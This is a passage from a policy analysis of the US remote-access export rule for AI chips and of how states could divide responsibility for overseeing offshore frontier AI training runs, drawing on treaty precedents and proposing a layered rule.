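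BIS says its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. According to WilmerHale, BIS considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company is the data center's primary remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS wants companies that violated the rule to disclose the violations voluntarily. If BIS is right, some deals violated the rule even though the parties described them as legal at the time.

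The 50 percent test and the 12 million TPP threshold can give opposite results. If ByteDance rented 40,000 of 100,000 H100s at one site, it would not be the primary user, but its share of the computing power would be more than 50 times the new threshold. If it rented 200 of 300 H100s at another site, it would be the primary user, but its 3.2 million TPP would be far below the threshold. The new rule therefore covers many arrangements that even BIS's broad reading of the old one did not.

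The main objection is that BIS had told companies the opposite. Wiley Rein cites the 2009 and 2014 opinions and concludes that US export controls did not prevent data centers from offering remote access before November 2026. The National Law Review commentary mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

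BIS's argument is stronger than its critics suggest, because its old opinions were about providing a service to the person who logs in, while the 2023 rule controls the shipment of chips to the data center. If a supplier ships 2,000 chips that a cloud company has ordered solely for ByteDance, the chips are plausibly for ByteDance. The argument is weaker when an operator buys chips for the general market and a Chinese customer later rents more than half of them. The words "for an entity" don't suggest a 50 percent test, and if BIS had wanted the industry to follow one, it could have said so in its guidance of May 2025 or May 2026.

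Lawyers have also questioned the new rule's legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, covers exports and transfers of items. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to extend those powers to remote access. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without that extension.

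The requirement is easiest to defend when chips cross a border, because that is an ordinary export, and hardest to defend when an operator rents out chips it has owned for years. If a court rejected BIS's theory that a new use is a transfer, the rule would still restrict new shipments but lose much of its power over installed clusters.

### A rule about users that works through chips

Whether the remote-access rule applies depends on where the user is headquartered, and the United States claims the authority to impose it because the chips contain American technology. For Aolani's cluster, the requirement does not depend on Malaysia being the host state or on whether the chip owner counts as Caymanian or Singaporean.

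A company-nationality rule would apply to the same Chinese developers as the US rule, but it would make China responsible for their training, whereas the US rule gives a rival government the power to stop it. The US rule is therefore useful where China has made no commitment, but China has little reason to help enforce it.

The US claims broad control over chips. BIS kept its existing authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and these remain under US control after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign server. An operator that knows of a restricted use can't avoid US control by arguing that American parts are only a small share of the server's value.

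The United States still can't send inspectors to Johor without Malaysia's consent. It relies on suppliers, which need continued access to American chips, and on pressuring host states. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. This gives a host that would otherwise ignore its tenants a reason to cooperate, though mainly in finding the customers Washington wants to exclude.

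### What the rule does not cover

The rule also has a gap inside the United States. Its text does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a Texas data center, because those chips have not been exported. Some Chinese companies were already looking for capacity in the United States in November 2026. The Remote Access Security Act could help close this gap, because it would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to American technology. However, moving the work to Texas might improve coverage under a commitment on training runs, because the United States would then be the host state and could inspect the data center without asking another government.

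There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify.

ByteDance needs a lot of computing power for recommendations, so this exception could matter a great deal. The same chips can later train a language model without any visible change to the building. Monitoring their power use might not reveal the switch, because training recommender systems can also keep chips busy day and night. The operator would need information about the software or the model to be confident that ByteDance was following the rule.

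The rule does not cover chips made without American technology. Huawei's chips could become the main example if China begins to export them in large numbers, although the United States might claim jurisdiction over some of them because of the tools or designs used to make them. This gap is small now because Nvidia's chips are still the usual choice for offshore training, but it would grow if stricter controls encouraged data centers to buy from China.

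The rule also does not cover developers from unrestricted countries. An American, Emirati or French company can train a model of any size in Malaysia without triggering the remote-access requirement, unless it is working for or supplying models to a company from a restricted country.

### How companies and host states have responded

Nvidia set its 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business in early November, before BIS released the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A data center that met this quota would probably pass BIS's 50 percent test, but it could far exceed the new threshold of 12 million TPP. At a site with 100,000 B200s, Chinese companies could rent 49,000, with a combined TPP 147 times the threshold. Operators that adjusted their business to meet Nvidia's quota may therefore have to adjust it again.

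Law firms are advising operators to rewrite their contracts so that they can demand information about their customers' owners and clients. Morrison Foerster also suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. That could keep an operator's total below the threshold, but it could also make Chinese training easier to observe because it would run on an identifiable group of chips.

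Lenders have already delayed financing for Chinese-linked projects, and some Chinese developers have reported delays to their models. Their search for capacity in Europe gives them no legal advantage, because the rule applies there too. European capacity helps only if the operator does not recognize the customer as Chinese. Beijing's strongest response may come through trade negotiations. BIS has twice suspended its Affiliates Rule during the truce with China, and it could make the same concession on remote access.

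Malaysia announced its planned disclosure law three days before BIS released the rule. Better records of chips and customers could help Malaysian operators satisfy American suppliers and help the government show BIS that its controls work. But Washington would still make each licensing decision. Singapore also has reason to be frustrated, because BIS will now judge shipments there partly by how well the country cooperates on enforcement, even though Singaporean authorities say Washington gave them little help with their own investigations.

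The rule may still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and companies will probably challenge the low threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. But the comment period does not delay the requirements, so operators have to comply in the meantime.

### Why denying access is different from making training safe

BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from using American chips in ways that threaten the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance among the dangers BIS cites. Some of these dangers could also concern states that made a commitment on frontier AI. But a commitment would also apply to an American company's dangerous training run, and it would require someone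 to examine the model's likely capabilities and the developer's safeguards.

BIS could learn from a license application who wants the chips and how many, and approve it without learning anything about the planned model's safety. If BIS refused, the developer might train the same model more slowly in China, where no US license condition could affect its safeguards.

One argument for the rule is safety. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they may train fewer models above 10^26 FLOP, and governments may have more time to prepare for the most capable ones. The possible delays at Moonshot suggest this effect could be large. But the rule delays only Chinese developers, and nobody has to use the extra time for evaluations. American competitors might even see the delay as a chance to move faster.

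The United States also has no obligations to other countries under the rule. It can grant a license, or suspend or withdraw the requirement, without consulting them, and it does not have to share what it learns. Under a national commitment, other states could complain if the United States stopped reporting or evaluating the training runs it was responsible for.

Some parts of the rule could still be useful for such a commitment, especially the ownership checks and the definition of linked data centers. But a Chinese company has good reason to hide information that BIS could use to refuse a license. If the company declared a plan to train on 20,000 B200s in Johor, BIS could refuse the license for those chips, whereas the same declaration under a commitment would start an evaluation.

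## What happens when states use different rules, or combine them?

If each state chose its own rule for assigning training runs, two governments could be responsible for a run in Malaysia while none was responsible for a run in Texas. Treaties on weapons, outer space and the climate have faced similar overlaps, and parts of their solutions could help states share supervision of a run.

### Five arrangements under three rules

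The table shows how each rule applies to five arrangements. It assigns each company to the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. None of the five is a confirmed training run above 10^26 FLOP.

| Arrangement | Status | Territorial rule | Company-nationality rule | Chip-ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance on Aolani's chips in Malaysia | Full cluster planned, financing uncertain | Malaysia | China | Singapore, if Aolani's managers work there |
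| ByteDance on Oracle's chips in Malaysia | Reported use | Malaysia | China | United States, if Oracle owns the chips |
| OpenAI in Abu Dhabi | Hypothetical run | UAE | United States | UAE if G42 owns the chips, United States if Oracle does |
| UAE developer on UAE-owned chips at home | Hypothetical run | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| US developer in a Humain facility | Hypothetical run | Saudi Arabia | United States | Saudi Arabia, if Humain owns the chips |

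The two ByteDance arrangements differ only in who owns the chips. Under a chip-ownership rule, ByteDance could move responsibility from Singapore to the United States by changing its supplier, even if the same engineers trained the same model in the same Malaysian state. Under the other two rules, changing the supplier would not change which state is responsible.

The UAE developer's run is a useful comparison, although it is not offshore training. All three rules make the UAE responsible for it, so there is no dispute, but no other government has a reason to check what the UAE reports.

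### Coverage as more states join

The next table shows how many of the five arrangements each rule covers as the group of committed states grows. The chip ownership counts are for cases where the conditions in the first table hold.

| States with the commitment | Territorial rule | Company-nationality rule | Chip-ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 or 2 of 5 |
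| Those two, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All of these, Malaysia and Singapore | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

If only the United States and China take part, a territorial rule covers none of the runs in the table, because neither country hosts any of them. A company-nationality rule covers every run except the UAE developer's. A chip-ownership rule covers ByteDance's use of Oracle's chips, and it covers OpenAI in Abu Dhabi only if Oracle owns the chips there.

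When the Gulf hosts join, the territorial rule covers the three Gulf runs. The chip-ownership rule then covers OpenAI whoever owns the chips, since both possible owners are from committed states. Only Aolani's cluster remains uncovered under that rule. It would be covered if Singapore joined, or if the United Kingdom joined and the rule used an incorporation test.

These totals count each arrangement equally, though one large cluster can matter more than the other four together. They also depend on China's membership in the largest group. If China left, the company-nationality rule would no longer cover the two ByteDance runs and would cover only three of the five arrangements, while the other two rules would still cover all five.

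Changing location matters more under the territorial rule. ByteDance could leave Malaysia for Indonesia, which belongs to none of the three groups. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, has already used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science, according to a report that Tan cites. That cluster is too small for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but larger ones could follow.

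Proposals for AI treaties often assume a different group of signatories. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a limit on training compute, while some states with much less capability stay outside. Finke thinks all states that could house frontier development would probably sign, but tests the more pessimistic case. In that case, Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would be outside the agreement. A territorial rule would again cover none of the five arrangements, and a company-nationality rule would cover four.

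Offshore training also weakens the assumption that states outside a treaty have much less AI capability than its members. A state with no leading AI developer can still have a cluster big enough for a frontier training run, and a foreign company can rent it. A treaty that relies on this assumption would therefore have to define a country's capability by the chips located there as well as the skills of its companies.

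### When the United States and Malaysia choose different rules

Suppose only the United States and Malaysia have made the commitment. The United States chooses the company-nationality rule because its companies train in many countries. Malaysia chooses the territorial rule because it has many data centers and few developers. The table shows which states are responsible for a training run, depending on where the developer comes from and where it trains.

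| Developer | Trains in the United States | Trains in Malaysia | Trains in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | United States and Malaysia | United States |
| Malaysian | Nobody | Malaysia | Nobody |
| Chinese | Nobody | Malaysia | Nobody |

If the United States takes responsibility for training runs by its own companies and Malaysia for runs on its own territory, both states' commitments cover an American developer's run in Malaysia. Neither covers a Malaysian developer's run in Texas, because the company is foreign to the United States and the data center is outside Malaysia. American officials could reach the data center, but under the rule their government chose, the run would not be their responsibility.

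A Chinese company training in Texas falls into the same gap. China could close it by joining and choosing the company-nationality rule, but then China and Malaysia would both be responsible for ByteDance's runs in Malaysia. If China joined under the territorial rule instead, the gap in Texas would remain.

States can prevent these mismatches by each accepting both duties, which cover every run on their territory and every run by their own developers. A run is then left uncovered only when neither the host state nor the developer's home state has made the commitment. The drawback is that when both have made it, both are responsible for the same offshore run. If all six states in the largest group accepted both duties, four of the five arrangements would have two responsible governments, and only the UAE developer's run would have one.

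When two states report the same training run, it can be counted twice in the totals. If China reported a ByteDance run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP under the parent company's name and Malaysia reported it under a local subsidiary's name, a shared register would show two runs and 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. States could avoid this by giving every run a number before it starts and requiring the operator, the owner and the developer to use that number.

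Evaluation by two governments can also cause problems. If approval from either government were enough, the developer would go to the more lenient one. If the developer needed approval from both, it would have to satisfy two sets of officials, who might want different tests. The commitment therefore has to specify whether one state's evaluation counts for the other.

### How other treaties divide responsibility

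Nuclear safeguards, the checks that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, combine several ways of linking an activity to a state. Article III(1) of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) covers peaceful nuclear activities in a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". A state therefore can't avoid safeguards by moving its own material to a foreign site.

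A treaty provision in a University of Oregon database, whose wording matches the Biological Weapons Convention, uses almost the same formula. It requires a state to "prohibit and prevent" banned work, so it puts more weight on private conduct. For AI, such a formula would clearly make Malaysia responsible for training in Johor. It could also make China responsible, if "jurisdiction" includes a Chinese company's conduct abroad.

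"Control" is less helpful because in the formula it means control by the state. ByteDance controls its training run, but that doesn't prove the Chinese government does. The UAE has a closer connection to a G42 cluster, since its national security adviser controls the company, though OpenAI might still decide what the chips do.

States still disagree about who has control when one country's equipment is in another. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in some allied countries under an arrangement known as nuclear sharing, but the NPT forbids it to transfer the weapons or control over them. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, calls the legality of nuclear sharing an "intractable problem". If an AI commitment relied on the word "control", states could have similar disputes over who controls a rented cluster.

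The nuclear comparison also fails because the evidence is different. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare it with the records, but a finished training run leaves a file and some logs, both of which the developer can move or delete.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats companies differently depending on where they act. Article VII(1), as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit banned activities by "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory", and legal persons include companies. For conduct abroad, it applies a party's criminal law only to activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

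If an AI commitment copied these clauses, China would have to apply its criminal law to the engineers who took their suitcases to Malaysia in March 2025, but not to the company that sent them. The convention neither requires nor forbids a state to regulate its companies abroad. An AI commitment could require it by adding "and legal persons" to the second clause.

This omission matters little in the convention because nearly every country has joined, so a company that makes chemical weapons abroad will almost certainly be on another party's territory. An AI commitment would probably start with far fewer members, so the same omission would matter much more. A criminal prohibition is also a poor model for a duty to evaluate lawful work, because prosecutors usually act after the event.

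Other parts of the convention are more useful. Article VII requires parties to give each other legal assistance, name a national authority as a point of contact and protect confidential information. The inspection rules also cover cases where the inspected state's site is on another state's territory. Paragraph 35 in Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the "inspected State Party or Host State Party" to let the inspection team enter at once and do everything in its power to ensure the team's safe conduct. An AI commitment could distinguish between the developer's home state and the host state in the same way.

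The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes closest to addressing the problem of private companies, and it gives different states different duties. Article VI makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies (United Nations, 2002). It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities. For AI, this would mean licensing a training run before it starts and checking it until it ends.

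Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes several states liable if a space object causes damage, including the state that launches it, the state that procures the launch and the state whose territory or facility the launch uses. Under Article VIII, the state that registers the object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. One satellite can therefore have one registering state and several liable states.

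The Outer Space Treaty does not say how to identify the "appropriate" state, which an AI commitment has to do. The answer is often easier in space because, under Article II, no state can claim territory there. Malaysia can inspect the data centers ByteDance uses in Johor and cut their power, but no host government has that control over a satellite. Launches are also few and easy to see, and a satellite, unlike a trained model, cannot be copied to another country.

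Countries avoid overlaps in their greenhouse-gas inventories by counting emissions where they occur. Under the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, a national total covers the country's territory and the offshore areas under its jurisdiction. Emissions from international flights and voyages do not fit this method, so countries report them separately, based on where the ships and aircraft refuel, and leave them out of their national totals. The UN's aviation and shipping agencies deal with those emissions.

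States could do something similar with disputed training runs. The host would enter each run in a separate register, and an international body would evaluate it. That would be better than leaving a run out while lawyers argued about the nationality of a joint venture.

Emissions inventories and AI commitments have different purposes. An inventory produces a sum, so counting a ton of emissions twice makes the result wrong. An AI evaluation tests a particular model for danger, so repeating it does no harm and may find something the first evaluation missed. Leaving out a small share of emissions changes a national total only slightly, but a single unexamined training run could produce the most dangerous model of the year.

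### What the drafts of AI treaties say

Researchers have proposed several AI treaties, and some already divide duties between companies and states. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have banned development above one compute threshold and required states to regulate AI above another.

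*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which compute providers would report how much compute their customers use, "to the best of their ability". AI safety institutes would decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the states parties would bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, including pauses in development. But the term "states parties" does not by itself establish whether Malaysia, China or Singapore would be responsible for Aolani's cluster.

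The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, members would report its code, data and expected size to a technical body.

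These thresholds are far below the hypothetical commitment's 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would pass the lower one in about five minutes and the upper one in less than nine hours. The draft also calls for continuous monitoring at the data centers.

The draft would require each party to apply the limits to "any entity within its jurisdiction". It defines 20 terms, including "training run" and "AI chips", but not "jurisdiction". ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia would be within Malaysia's jurisdiction because it operates there, but China could claim jurisdiction over the parent company. Malaysia and China could each reasonably think that it had to report the subsidiary's training run, or that the other state would.

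A third state could have a claim through the data center's operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes operators as jurisdictional "hooks" through which their home states can reach facilities abroad. For Oracle's site in Johor, that state is the United States. The review adds that claiming jurisdiction doesn't necessarily give a state control over the equipment or the data.

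It also notes that a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct with "substantial effects" on its territory. A dangerous model could have such effects almost everywhere, so on a broad reading nearly every party would have to report every large training run. The drafters could avoid this by defining an entity within a state's jurisdiction as one that trains on that state's territory or has its ultimate parent there.

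Which state files the report would matter less under Scher and colleagues' draft than under a looser commitment. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site, and both would have to approve a monitored run in writing before it started. For a run in Johor, these requirements would apply whether China or Malaysia filed the report. Each party would also keep a register of its chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

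The draft deals unevenly with states outside the coalition. A developer from such a state could rent chips in a member state, and the coalition would monitor those chips. A member state's developer could also use chips outside the coalition. The draft would make new chips hard to obtain there, but it couldn't remove the ones already installed. It would cover that developer only if "jurisdiction" were read to include companies abroad.

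### A rule with three layers

Instead of choosing one responsible state, a commitment could give each state the task that it is best placed to do:

- The developer's home state answers for the run. It obtains the plan, evaluates it and reports the result to the other states.
- The host state inspects the data center and confirms the number of chips and the dates.
- The chip owner's home state makes the owner report who has rented the chips, how many and for how long.

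Suppose ByteDance wants to train on 20,000 of Aolani's B200s for 90 days, and all six states in the largest group have made the commitment. ByteDance sends its plan to the Chinese government, which gives the run a number and evaluates the model's likely capabilities and the safeguards. Aolani reports the lease to Singapore. Singapore forwards the report to China and Malaysia, and Malaysian inspectors visit the site before training starts.

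The arrangement is useful because the three records can be compared. If ByteDance declared only 10,000 chips, the planned run would come to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, below the threshold. But Aolani's report would show 20,000 chips, enough for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and ByteDance would have to explain the difference before training began.

The rule also needs a fallback for states that have not joined. If the developer's home state has no commitment, the host state is responsible for the training run. If the host has no commitment either, responsibility passes to the chip owner's home state. The host comes before the chip owner's state because it can inspect the data center, while the owner may know nothing about the tenant.

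| Arrangement | Answers | Inspects | Obtains the owner's report | Answers if the developer's state has no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance on Aolani's chips | China | Malaysia | Singapore, if Aolani's managers work there | Malaysia |
| ByteDance on Oracle's chips | China | Malaysia | United States, if Oracle owns the chips | Malaysia |
| OpenAI in Abu Dhabi (hypothetical) | United States | UAE | UAE or United States | UAE |
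| UAE developer at home (hypothetical) | UAE | UAE | UAE | Nobody |
| US developer at Humain (hypothetical) | United States | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia, if Humain owns the chips | Saudi Arabia |

Uncertainty about who owns the chips matters less here than under a pure chip-ownership rule. The United States must evaluate OpenAI's plan whether G42 or Oracle owns the Abu Dhabi chips. A mistake about ownership could leave one of the three records missing, but it would not prevent the evaluation.

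For the three groups of states, the layered rule covers no more arrangements than the company-nationality rule. It covers four of the five with only the United States and China, and all five once the Gulf states join. It covers more than the company-nationality rule when a developer's home state is missing from the group. If China left the largest group, the company-nationality rule would cover three arrangements and the layered rule would cover all five. If the United States alone had made the commitment, the company-nationality rule would cover two arrangements and the layered rule would cover three, including ByteDance's use of Oracle's chips.

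The fallback could also encourage states to join. If China stayed out, Malaysia would ask ByteDance for its training plans, and if Malaysia stayed out too, the United States could ask for them through Oracle. China might prefer to join and do the evaluation itself.

The counts don show how well the training could be checked. If only the United States and China took part, one of them would be responsible for ByteDance's training in Johor, but neither would have a duty to inspect the data center. China could require ByteDance to rent only from operators that let outside auditors check the logs. This would be weaker than an inspection by Malaysia, because the auditors would need the operator's cooperation and Malaysia's permission.

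Another weakness is that, for the UAE developer, one government would do all three jobs and check its own records against each other. The commitment could require a foreign inspector whenever two or more of the jobs fall to the same state. This would also help at Humain, where the Saudi government would inspect a company it controls and pass on that company's report about its chips.

### The costs of involving three governments

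Three governments can each give a different order. China might approve ByteDance's plan while Malaysia, after finding more chips than the plan mentions, orders Aolani to stop. The simplest solution is to let either the host or the home state pause a run, but let neither force it to continue. A developer that has saved a recent copy of the model can resume training later.

Pauses are still expensive. If Aolani's planned $2.5 billion of hardware lasted five years, each idle day would waste about $1.4 million of its value, before counting staff, rent or the delay to the model. A government could also use a pause to hurt a competitor. Scher and colleagues accept a large risk of this, since either American or Chinese inspectors could withhold approval from a monitored run. Under a milder commitment, a pause could expire after two weeks unless the state showed a mismatch in the records.

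That limit would not bind the United States when it used its export controls. If a lease needed a US license, Washington could block the lease even after China and Malaysia had approved the run. The United States would have to promise separately not to use information from the commitment in licensing decisions, and China could do little to check whether it kept that promise.

Host governments may object too. Tan expects other countries to resist US controls on cloud customers because the controls would cost host countries business and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. Hosts may find a layered rule easier to accept because it gives them a role of their own. But Malaysia would be carrying out inspections partly for the benefit of China, Singapore and the United States, and could reasonably ask them to share the cost.

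Each additional government involved makes secrecy harder. ByteDance would not want the United States, Oracle's home state, to learn when its next model was due. Tan says US law allows the government to collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and he thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries partly for this reason. A formal duty to report tenants would give them another reason to avoid American chip owners.

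The drafts differ on how widely to share what states report. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' text would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, another version of the same draft, would have an international agency keep that information confidential unless it finds a violation. Sharing the information helps rivals check each other, while keeping it confidential protects developers better but requires the other states to trust the agency.

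The layered rule can limit the damage by giving each government only the information its job requires. Malaysia needs the number of chips, the dates and the declared size of the run, but not the training data. Singapore needs the lease. Scher and colleagues would also forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the facility. The host could know in advance who might come. Parties to the chemical weapons treaty receive the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. These limits would not hide the size and timing of the run, which alone would be valuable to a competitor.

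Finally, each state may wait for another. China could postpone its evaluation until Malaysia has counted the chips, while Malaysia waits for China to approve the plan before visiting the site. Singapore might assume that both have already spoken to Aolani. The training run could then go unchecked, and each government could blame the other two.

Deadlines would help, but the commitment also has to specify what happens when a state misses one. If the developer could start anyway, a government that wanted the run to go ahead could allow it by doing nothing. If the developer had to wait, a slow or hostile government could block the run indefinitely. As a compromise, the evaluation could pass to the next state in the fallback order after, say, 30 days. A state that made the commitment but neglected it would then lose its role, as if it had never joined. For ByteDance's run, Malaysia would take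 over the evaluation from China.

The fallback also has to work when a state withdraws. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement to limit AI, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took around four months. A 90-day run that began on the day of the notice would finish about a month before the withdrawal took effect, but one that began two months later would still be under way. The commitment could keep the departing state responsible for any run that began before it left, but other states would have little power to enforce this. The next state in the order should therefore receive a copy of the evaluation when the departing state gives notice.
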